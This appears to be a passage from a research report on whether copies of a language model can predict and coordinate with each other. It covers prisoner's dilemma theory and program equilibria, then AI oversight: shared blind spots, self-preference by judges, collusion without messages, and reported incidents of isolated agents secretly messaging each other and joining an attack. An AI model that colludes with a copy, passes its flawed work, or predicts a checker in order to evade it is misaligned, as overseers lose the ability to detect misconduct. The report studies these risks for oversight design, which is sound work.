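In all of these, the models chose between stated options in hypothetical situations. Hao and Ho did not give any model a real copy to deal with or ask it to predict what a copy would do. A model can also regard its copy as a separate individual and still predict it accurately, as one identical twin might predict the other. Teaching a model that every copy is itself could even make its predictions worse, if it led the model to assume that the other copy has all the information it has.

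## What happens when each copy tries to predict the other

When copy A predicts whether copy B will recommend a heater, B is only trying to answer its customer. The task changes if B's choice depends on what it expects A to do. Suppose each copy decides by simulating the other and choosing its best response. To simulate B, A has to run B's decision process, which begins by simulating A. The simulated A has to simulate B in turn, and this repeats without end, so neither copy ever reaches a decision, however fast it runs.

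A language model would not run for ever, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and developers limit the length of written reasoning. When it stopped simulating, it would need another basis for its answer. An explicit modeller can stop at a general belief, such as that assistants usually cooperate. Copies that match by default don't predict each other at all, but they often succeed in matching games anyway.

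The regress also requires both copies to simulate each other. In Filan's (2026) interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes how simulation can work if one player goes first. If A commits to simulating B and copying whatever B does, and B then chooses, B has a good reason to cooperate. The regress arises when both players make this commitment at the same time.

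### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Two copies of one model might bargain on behalf of different customers, each trying to do well only for its own. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of such a conflict. Each player either cooperates, which gives the other player 3 points, or defects, which gives itself 1 point. These are the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*:

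| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The same holds for B. If both players follow this argument, they get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

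Identical deterministic copies with the same context always make the same choice, so either both get 3 points or both get 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this means they should cooperate.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, defended cooperation in an essay that first appeared as a magazine column in 1983. His argument has four steps:

1. If reasoning alone determines what to do, perfect reasoners in the same situation will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39.
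2. So either all such players cooperate or all of them defect.
3. Each of them does better if all cooperate.
4. So a perfect reasoner will cooperate.

Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on each other to do the same. They avoid the regress of working out what the other thinks about what they think, because they only need to notice that the situation is symmetric.

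He tried the idea on 20 friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all 19 others. In each pairing, both players earned $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Had all 20 cooperated, each would have earned $57. Even most of the cooperators had reasons other than his idea. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

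One friend, Scott Buresh, used himself as a simulation of the others. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted very accurately that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting, and defected. Hofstadter thought Buresh had overlooked that the others could make the same calculation. The case shows that self-simulation can predict what others will do without giving the predictor any reason to cooperate.

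The first step of the argument is easier to accept for copies than for friends, because copies will reach the same answer even if their reasoning is mistaken. For friends, the step assumes that sound reasoning leads everyone to the same answer, which is doubtful.

Similarity can also make doubts worse. In a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, 20 people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. A player who thinks each of the other 19 will refrain with probability q expects 1,000 × q¹⁹ dollars from refraining. This is more than $100 only if q is above about 0.89. A copy that simulates itself and finds a 12% tendency to push should therefore expect to do better by pushing, and the other 19 copies will reason the same way, which Hofstadter called "reverberant doubt".

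### Newcomb's problem and the causal reply

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a visible $1,000 or leave it. They also get $1 million if someone has predicted that they will leave the $1,000. The choice doesn't affect the prediction, so taking the $1,000 always makes them $1,000 richer than leaving it would. Yet if the predictor is good, people who leave it usually get the million.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other doesn't take theirs. Lewis says one could predict what someone will do by putting a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watching. The other prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one. José Luis Bermúdez later challenged this argument, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defended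 it.

The replica doesn't have to be very good for the puzzle to arise. Suppose a copy playing for the points in the table thinks that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability m, whichever choice it makes. It expects 3m points if it cooperates and

m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m

if it defects. Cooperating gives the higher figure if m is above 2/3. In Lewis's version, where the million is so much larger than the thousand, the threshold is only 0.5005.

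Two copies can agree often and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time and knows it. Two copies then make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), well above 2/3. But the software samples each answer separately, so the other copy cooperates 90% of the time whichever choice this one makes. The chance of a match is therefore 90% if this copy cooperates and 10% if it defects. Lewis's measure of reliability averages the two, giving 50%, which is no better than chance. One copy's choice is evidence about the other's only if the copy is unsure how likely their shared weights make each of them to cooperate.

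People who think a player should cooperate with a good enough replica treat the player's choice as evidence of what the replica will do. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, considered only what the choice causes. He thought it rational to defect however similar the players are, even if they are certain to choose alike, because a player's choice doesn't affect the other's, and defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, gave much the same reason for defecting, although he lost sleep over the decision.

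Hofstadter agrees that nothing passes between the players. He imagines the others' answers already sealed in envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 should now expect to find 39 in the envelopes, though her correction doesn't change their contents. He thinks a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should likewise expect the others to have cooperated.

The two sides disagree about what a copy should hold fixed when it compares its options. Lewis holds the other copy's choice fixed, because nothing the first copy does can affect it. Hofstadter holds fixed the fact that both choices come from the same reasoning. One argument for Hofstadter is that Lewis's comparison relies on the outcomes worth 4 and 0, which identical deterministic copies cannot reach. A causal decision theorist can reply that anyone choosing between options has to consider some they will not take.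 Better prediction cannot resolve this disagreement, because two copies that both accept Lewis's view can predict each other perfectly and still get only 1 point each.

The disagreement matters less to a developer who sets the probability p with which both copies cooperate. On average, each copy then gets 3p points from the other's choice and 1 − p from its own, a total of 1 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1. Even a causal decision theorist can recommend setting p to 1, because the developer's decision affects both copies.

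### Programs that read each other's code

Two developers who write their programs separately have no such control, but each can still make their program's choice depend on the other's program. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player can gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the term "program equilibrium" and showed that cooperation is possible in a single round. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 3 points each. If one of them submits a different program, the original defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 point. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described equivalent programs in the 1980s.

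The same method can enforce unequal bargains. For example, the first player's program might cooperate 60% of the time and the second player's always, with each program set to defect if the other player submits anything else. The first player then averages 3.4 points and the second 1.8. The second player can't do better by switching, because any other program would earn at most 1 point.

This program only compares text and doesn't predict behaviour, so an extra space is enough to make it defect. Two programs that do the same thing will defect against each other if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Copies of a language model would often fail the test too, because in a program game the context would count as part of the program. Two copies with different prompts would be different programs, as would a model and a fine-tuned version of it.

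### Simulation that sometimes stops

A less fragile program would ignore the other program's text and respond to what it does. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice.

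Suppose ε is 0.1 and the program meets its twin:

1. A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B's program.
2. The simulated B has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs A's program, and so on.
3. Each run has a 10% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 1/0.1 = 10 runs on average. About 12% of chains go on for more than 20 runs.
4. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the result. A therefore always cooperates, and so does B, which starts a chain of its own.

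Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only in the 10% of cases where it doesn't look. It then averages 0.9 points and the defector 1.3. That is more than the 1 point for mutual defection, but far less than the 3 points the defector could have had by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p gets

3(0.1 + 0.9p) + (1 − p) = 1.3 + 1.7p,

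so it does best by always cooperating. The incentive disappears if ε is too large, because the program then cooperates too often whatever its opponent does. With these payoffs, Oesterheld's proof covers values of ε up to 2/3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program does something similar in a single round, using simulated moves instead of past ones.

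Differences in wording don't matter to this program, and the two players can even use different values of ε. But it is sensitive to small differences in behaviour. Imagine a near-copy with a fault that makes it defect in 5% of its runs. If x is the original's chance of cooperating and y the near-copy's, then

x = 0.1 + 0.9y and y = 0.95(0.1 + 0.9x).

In the solution, the original cooperates about 80% of the time and the near-copy about 78%. A 5% fault makes both defect about a fifth of the time because it can occur at any point in the chain, and every earlier program copies the result. If ε is 0.01, the chains are longer and cooperation falls to about 28%. A lower ε therefore reduces losses to defectors but makes cooperation with an imperfect copy more fragile. This fragility is much the same problem as reverberant doubt.

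### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As long as only true statements can be proved from those axioms, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

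Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each program's search seems to depend on the other's result, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, says that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, gave the wrong answer at first.

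The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that for any statement P in arithmetic, if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. So the system cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable. It can prove this only for the particular statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because it seems obvious that anything provable is true.

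Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues' proof then goes as follows:

1. FairBot 2's code makes it cooperate if A is provable. So if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, each of them is provable.
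4. From steps 2 and 3, if "A and B" is provable, then it is true. Anyone can prove this by reading the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The argument works for defection as well as cooperation, regardless of which outcome is better. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that if two programs each defect whenever they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both will defect. The programmer therefore has to choose the right statement for the programs to try to prove.

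The original FairBot can't be written as a real program, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Critch considered versions that check only proofs up to a fixed length and defect if they find none. If the limit is too low, two of these programs defect against each other. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if their limits and code differ.

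A variant by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell comes closer to superrationality. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. The proof is trivial when the opponent is an exact copy, because "if this program cooperates, this program cooperates" is true of any program. Hofstadter claimed that all will choose alike, but this program has to prove it about each opponent.

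### Simulation and proof compared

The three kinds of program differ in what they need and in how they treat other programs:

| | Exact-copy program | Stopped simulation | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The other program's text | A way to run the other program | The text, and axioms for reasoning about programs |
| Cost of meeting its twin | One comparison | About 1/ε runs on average | A search for a proof |
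| Twin with trivial changes to its code | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Program that always defects | Defects | Cooperates with probability ε | Defects |
| Program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the last row, simulation and FairBot both score one point less than they safely could have. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

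Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the simulating program and the proof-based ones also cooperate with each other. When ε is 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates with the simulating program only if it requires no more than 90% certainty that its opponent would defect against a defector. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others.

Running a program resembles self-simulation, and proving something about it resembles explicit modelling, since the proof applies general principles to a description. The first comparison is imperfect because Oesterheld's program runs its opponent's code, whereas a model that simulates itself runs its own decision process, on the assumption that the other's is the same. This difference doesn't matter for an exact copy in the same context, but with a near-copy, Oesterheld's program reproduces the other's behaviour, faults included, while the self-simulating model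 predicts its own. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool that runs a fresh copy, which is closer to what Oesterheld's program does.

FairBot has its opponent's complete code, and its conclusions are certain if the axioms are sound. An explicit modeller with a rough belief that assistants tend to cooperate has neither advantage. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for cases where players have good beliefs about each other, but is unsure whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

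Filan points out that simulation gets slower as ε gets smaller, with the two programs going back and forth to no purpose, whereas the proof for two FairBots involves no such repetition. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the intermediate runs. For language models, though, simulation has a large practical advantage. A large neural network is easy to run, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

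### More than two players

With three players, stopped simulation can lead to an ever-growing number of runs. Each program would have to simulate both of the others, so with ε at 0.1 each run starts 1.8 new ones on average. The expected number of new runs reaches about 357 at the tenth level and keeps growing.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number of simulations down but hides information. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can keep players 2 and 3 cooperating only by punishing whichever of them defects first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for doing so, and player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

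They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.07. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so each program acts as though two rounds have already taken place. It reconstructs those rounds by running every program, itself included, on shortened lists. With the first two numbers removed, the list begins with 0.07, and every program chooses without running any simulations. With only the first removed, every program responds to one earlier round. The process ends because all the simulations stop at 0.07. A program's list does not indicate whether the program is being simulated or making its real choice.

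Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared list of random numbers, such programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs the players could reach, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. This is almost everything Tennenholtz's method can achieve, and it doesn't require the programs to have identical text. But the players have to agree on the scheme, including which random numbers to use and when to stop.

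Without a shared list of random numbers, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes. Each program uses its own random numbers, so two programs may simulate different histories. For example, one may simulate a history in which a third player defected and should be punished, while the other simulates one in which everyone cooperated. A player can exploit this by defecting only occasionally, because the others will seldom all detect the defection and punish it together. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can fully make up for the lack of shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes remain possible is an open question.

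Shared randomness helps players coordinate a punishment because it makes their choices match. The same effect was harmful in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, where the copies needed to differ but a shared identifier usually made all four decide alike.

### Language models in the dilemma

Several recent experiments put language models in prisoner's dilemmas, but their designs reveal little about how a model treats a copy of itself. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament of repeated games against 240 classical strategies. The models did as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better, and they adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also used fixed strategies, 13 of them in its cooperation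 games, and found that how much models cooperate varies between providers and between generations. A fixed strategy such as tit for tat reacts to moves but doesn't predict them, so neither the regress nor superrationality arises in these games.

Repeated play also makes cooperation harder to interpret. A player in a repeated game has reason to cooperate because the other can retaliate later, so cooperation would not show that a model had reasoned about its similarity to the other player. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents built on Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 and Cogito 14B in repeated dilemmas. The Qwen3 and Phi-4 agents needed both repeated play and competition between groups to sustain cooperation.

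*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models from five families over 100 rounds, using the payoffs in the table above. Its prompts called the two options blue and yellow and did not name the game, which is sensible because models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma and might repeat a familiar argument. But the study was about whether models reproduce human behaviour. Its prompt told the model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and a model that accepts this description has no reason to think about copies of itself.

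A better test would use a single round, disguised in the same way, and vary only what the model learns about its opponent. The opponent would be either an exact copy with the same prompt or an unrelated player who cooperates exactly as often as the copy does. A causal decision theorist would defect against both, while a superrational player would cooperate only with the copy. A model that is simply generous would cooperate with both, so testing it against the copy alone would not distinguish it from a superrational player.

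The closest results so far come from games with no temptation to defect. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching game, telling models that they were playing with a copy made little difference. In Hayler and colleagues' game with the light, it led GPT-5.2 to rely on a shared convention that did not exist. If models made a similar assumption in a prisoner's dilemma, some would cooperate with a copy, assuming it must do the same, and get nothing when the copy's separately sampled answer was "defect".

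Developers could also have language models carry out Oesterheld's procedure instead of leaving them to reason about each other. Each copy would need a tool that runs the other copy with its actual prompt, and a private random number to determine when it cooperates without running the other. The models that Ezaki and colleagues tested reliably acted on such numbers. With ε at 0.1, each player's decision would take about ten runs of the model. The 5% fault shows the risk, because a model that occasionally misread its instructions would pass each mistake up the whole chain of runs.

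## What changes when one copy checks another

In most of the games so far, the copies had equal roles. Their roles differ when one copy, the checker, looks for mistakes or misconduct in the work of another, the author. Prediction can help the checker, but it can also help a misbehaving author foresee what the checker will miss.

### Untrusted monitoring

In untrusted monitoring, developers use an untrusted model to look for bad behaviour by another model, often a copy of the first. They call a model trusted if they are confident that it won't work against them. They are usually confident because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm undetected, so a trusted checker tends to be weaker than the model it checks.

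*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes that human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and that models' mistakes become harder to find as the models improve. A copy of the model that did the work is a fast and available checker. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that already review their own changes, and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe.

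A copy checking another copy's work can miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. It can also favour work like its own, or collude with the other copy by deliberately letting bad work through.

| | Shared blind spot | Favouring its own work | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the checker see the flaw? | No | Often, but it rates the flaw as less serious | Yes |
| What if an unrelated author makes the same mistake? | It still misses it | It is more likely to object | It objects |
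| Do the copies need a common intention? | No | No | Yes |
| Do their choices need to match? | No | No | Yes, if they can't exchange messages |

### Shared mistakes

Suppose a checker answers a multiple-choice question itself and passes the author's answer if the two agree. It will pass a wrong answer with probability

a × s,

where a is the chance that the checker also gets the question wrong, and s is the chance that it then picks the same wrong option. With four options, a checker that errs on 20% of questions, independently of the author, and picks its wrong options at random passes 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%, of the author's mistakes. A deterministic copy that answers from the same context repeats every mistake and so passes them all.

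Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured s for pairs of different models. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. These figures don't include a, so they don't show how many of one model's mistakes another would pass.

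Models made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. Models from different developers can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Using one to check the other would have been close to using a copy.

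More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. They measured similarity by

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e),

where o is how often two models' answers agree and e is how often they would agree if the models were independent but just as accurate. The correction matters because two accurate models agree often just by being right. If both are right 90% of the time on four-option questions, e is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 81%. If they actually agree 88% of the time, κ is about 0.36.

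Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

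Goel and colleagues compare AI judges that favor similar models to recruiters who prefer people like themselves. But shared mistakes may be enough to explain this favoritism, since a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The study's results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

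Neither study tested exact copies or the newest models, but both suggest that a copy is an extreme case of a general problem. These figures probably overstate the problem for tasks where a flaw is easier to recognise than to avoid. For example, a copy that would have written the same faulty code may still notice the fault when reading it.

### Recognising its own work

A model checking a copy's work might favour that work because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when shown it alongside one by a person or another model, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well these models recognised their own summaries. The better a model recognised its own summaries,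 the more it preferred them, though this correlation does not prove that recognition caused the preference.

Later models did poorly on a harder version of the task, where they judged a single text with nothing to compare it to. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models wrote 100 texts each, and then every model was asked whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500.

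When the models had to pick which of the ten had written a text, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with those names. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not yet been released. These answers look like explicit modelling based on general, and sometimes outdated, assumptions about AI models.

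In *More than Independent* (2026), Tan, Olhava and colleagues had three models reword short notes, then asked each model whether it had written them. Qwen3-8B answered yes for at least 98% of the notes, whichever model had reworded them. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for 37% of its own notes and 19% of the others', and gpt-oss-120B could not distinguish its own notes from the others'.

A model may still respond to its own writing in ways that its answers don't reveal. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-word probabilities, which shows how uncertain a model is about what comes next:

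H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. It is 0 if one word is certain, and about 0.90, using natural logarithms, if the model gives "cat" 60%, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. It was largest when the text appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, but Llama-3.1-70B also showed it when the text appeared in the user's turn, where a checker would normally read it.

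Llama-3.1-70B could also report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, by comparing the answer with what it had intended to write. This used a different mechanism from the one that lowered its entropy. A separate copy has no record of what the first copy intended, so this ability would not help it recognise the first copy's work. But the drop in entropy depends on the text and the weights, and the separate copy has both. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the best available, so the effect may differ in long tasks that mix a model's own text with files and search results.

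### Favouring its own work

Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and others that traces self-preference to familiarity, as judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable. A copy could then favour the author's work without knowing who wrote it. This would be a form of default similarity, since whatever made the author likely to write the text would also make the copy score it highly.

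Measuring self-preference is difficult because a judge may rate its own answer highly for other reasons. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one with how often it picks a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose it picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time. Only the 4-point difference is self-preference, and the other 36 points come from the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to such uncertainty, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). An equally capable judge from another company would probably make most of the same errors.

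Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

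The judges were then told either that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from another language model. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. What a checker is told about the author can therefore affect its scores even when the true author makes no difference.

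Self-preference appears in some tests on written answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in a medical evaluation, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked that same answer. Differences in answer quality can't explain this gap, because the judges were ranking the same answer. The gap could arise because a judge presumably writes by the same standards it later applies. The result also depends on whether self-preference is measured by scores or rankings. One judge gave its own answer a lower score than other judges did, but still ranked it above 93.7% of its competitors.

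Choosing another model from the same company may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several studies that found judges favouring models from their own family.

### Checking in the same conversation

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from models checking their own work without starting a new context. Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate actions and pieces of code, either in a fresh context or in the conversation where the work appeared as the model's own. Models usually rated the same work as safer or more correct in the second case. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave leaking confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 in the same conversation.

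Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. This is broadly consistent with the results of Chae and colleagues, whose labels changed scores by only about 0.4 points out of seven. Both effects are small compared with that of staying in the same conversation.

The leniency also made the ratings less informative, because it raised the ratings of bad work more than those of good work. Khullar and colleagues compared the ratings of code that passed a project's tests with those of code that failed. When the model rated the code in a fresh context, the passing code received the higher rating in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated the code later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably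 help.

A developer could easily miss this bias. It was much weaker, and often absent, when models rated another model's work in the same format, so a checker may perform better in tests on a fixed set of examples than it will in use.

These results favour using a separate copy as the checker over having a model check itself, because the copy can start with a fresh context. They also make collusion harder to identify. Khullar and colleagues consider the models they tested very unlikely to be scheming, even though a model that condemns a leak in one context and excuses it in another may look as though it is covering for itself.

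### Collusion without messages

Collusion requires both copies to be willing to break the rules. If they can't communicate, each must also make the choice that the other expects, and a mismatch may expose them. The copies could match because they make similar choices by default, as often happened in Ballestero and colleagues' matching game.

Tan and colleagues tested whether copies would break a rule against sharing quiz answers or using anyone else's. Each copy took the quiz with only half of the answers, and copies could pass on an answer only if they independently made matching choices. Averaged over five models, copies that lacked an answer obtained it from another copy and used it in 17% of opportunities in pairs and 56% in groups of 128. In the largest groups, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models.

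The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why willingness and matching are separate conditions. In groups of 16, its copies never shared answers while the rule forbade it, but did so in 55% of opportunities when the researchers removed the rule. They could match each other all along, but the rule had stopped them. Gemma 3 27B, however, broke the rule in 73% of opportunities in groups of the same size.

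Larger groups do better partly because a copy needs only one match. If each of eight copies has a 20% chance of making the matching choice, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Tan and colleagues used the behaviour of pairs to predict the rates in groups of up to 16, assuming that copies act independently. Their predictions were usually within about 2 percentage points. Shared habits can therefore explain most of the result without any copy simulating another. In the largest groups, most models exceeded the prediction because copies also responded to what others had already done.

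Mixing two models lowered the rate. All 11 mixtures of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B shared answers less often than the weighted average for groups of either model alone. The agreement rate explains why. If two models give each possible answer with probabilities p and q, then

½(Σp² + Σq²) − Σpq = ½Σ(p − q)²,

which can never be negative. On average, then, two copies of the same model match at least as often as a mixed pair. In this experiment, the chance of a matching choice was 30% for two copies of Qwen, 64% for two of Gemma and only 5% for one of each.

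This rule holds only on average. Qwen made its most common choice 51% of the time, so a different model that always made that choice would match Qwen 51% of the time, more often than another copy of Qwen does.

Telling models that the others were copies had a limited effect. Tan and colleagues compared prompts that mentioned "copies of you" with prompts that mentioned other instances of the same agent. For Gemma, the "copies of you" wording raised the rate by 18 points in groups of four and 11 points in groups of eight, but by less than 5 points in groups of 16 or more. In pairs, the closest case to one author and one checker, the increase was 5 points and may have been due to chance. The effect shrank in larger groups mostly because the prompt mentioned more copies. When the prompt told groups of four that there were 64 copies, most of the effect on their willingness to share answers disappeared.

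The experiment had no checker, and a model that shares quiz answers may still refuse to help a copy conceal serious harm, which is a much worse offence.

Two incidents in 2026 led to the study. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Sydney Von Arx and colleagues later found that other OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. Agents that can exchange messages don't have to guess each other's choices, so using different models would offer less protection. The agents in the July incident ran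 on more than one model and still worked together.

### What each view implies for choosing a checker

Suppose an AI author has to predict how often a checker will object to a certain kind of code. A copy of the author objects 30% of the time, and a different model objects 80% of the time. The author's estimate for AI reviewers in general is 75%.

| How the author predicts | A copy (truth: 30%) | A different model (truth: 80%) |
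|---|---|---|
| Simulates the checker with its own weights | 30% | 30% |
| Uses its general belief about AI reviewers | 75% | 75% |

Replacing the copy with the different model makes the simulation wrong by 50 points, but it reduces the general belief's error from 45 points to 5 because the new checker behaves more like a typical reviewer. If authors rely on general beliefs, a developer gains more from a checker that behaves unusually than from one that only has different weights.

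Under default similarity, the copy that writes the code doesn't predict how the reviewing copy will respond. It writes code that seems acceptable to it, and the reviewing copy tends to accept the code for the same reason. Using a different model as the reviewer helps to the extent that its standards and mistakes really differ from the writer's, but Kim's and Goel's groups found that developers can't assume they do.

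A copy may also behave differently from the author because its context is different. If a copy objects 30% of the time without special instructions and 80% of the time with them, an author that simulates it without those instructions will still predict 30%. An author that knows or guesses the instructions can include them in the simulation and predict correctly. An author's general beliefs about reviewers may also remain accurate, since it can expect a reviewer to have strict instructions without knowing their wording. Fine-tuning the checker also makes the author's simulation less accurate if it changes how the checker judges this kind of work.

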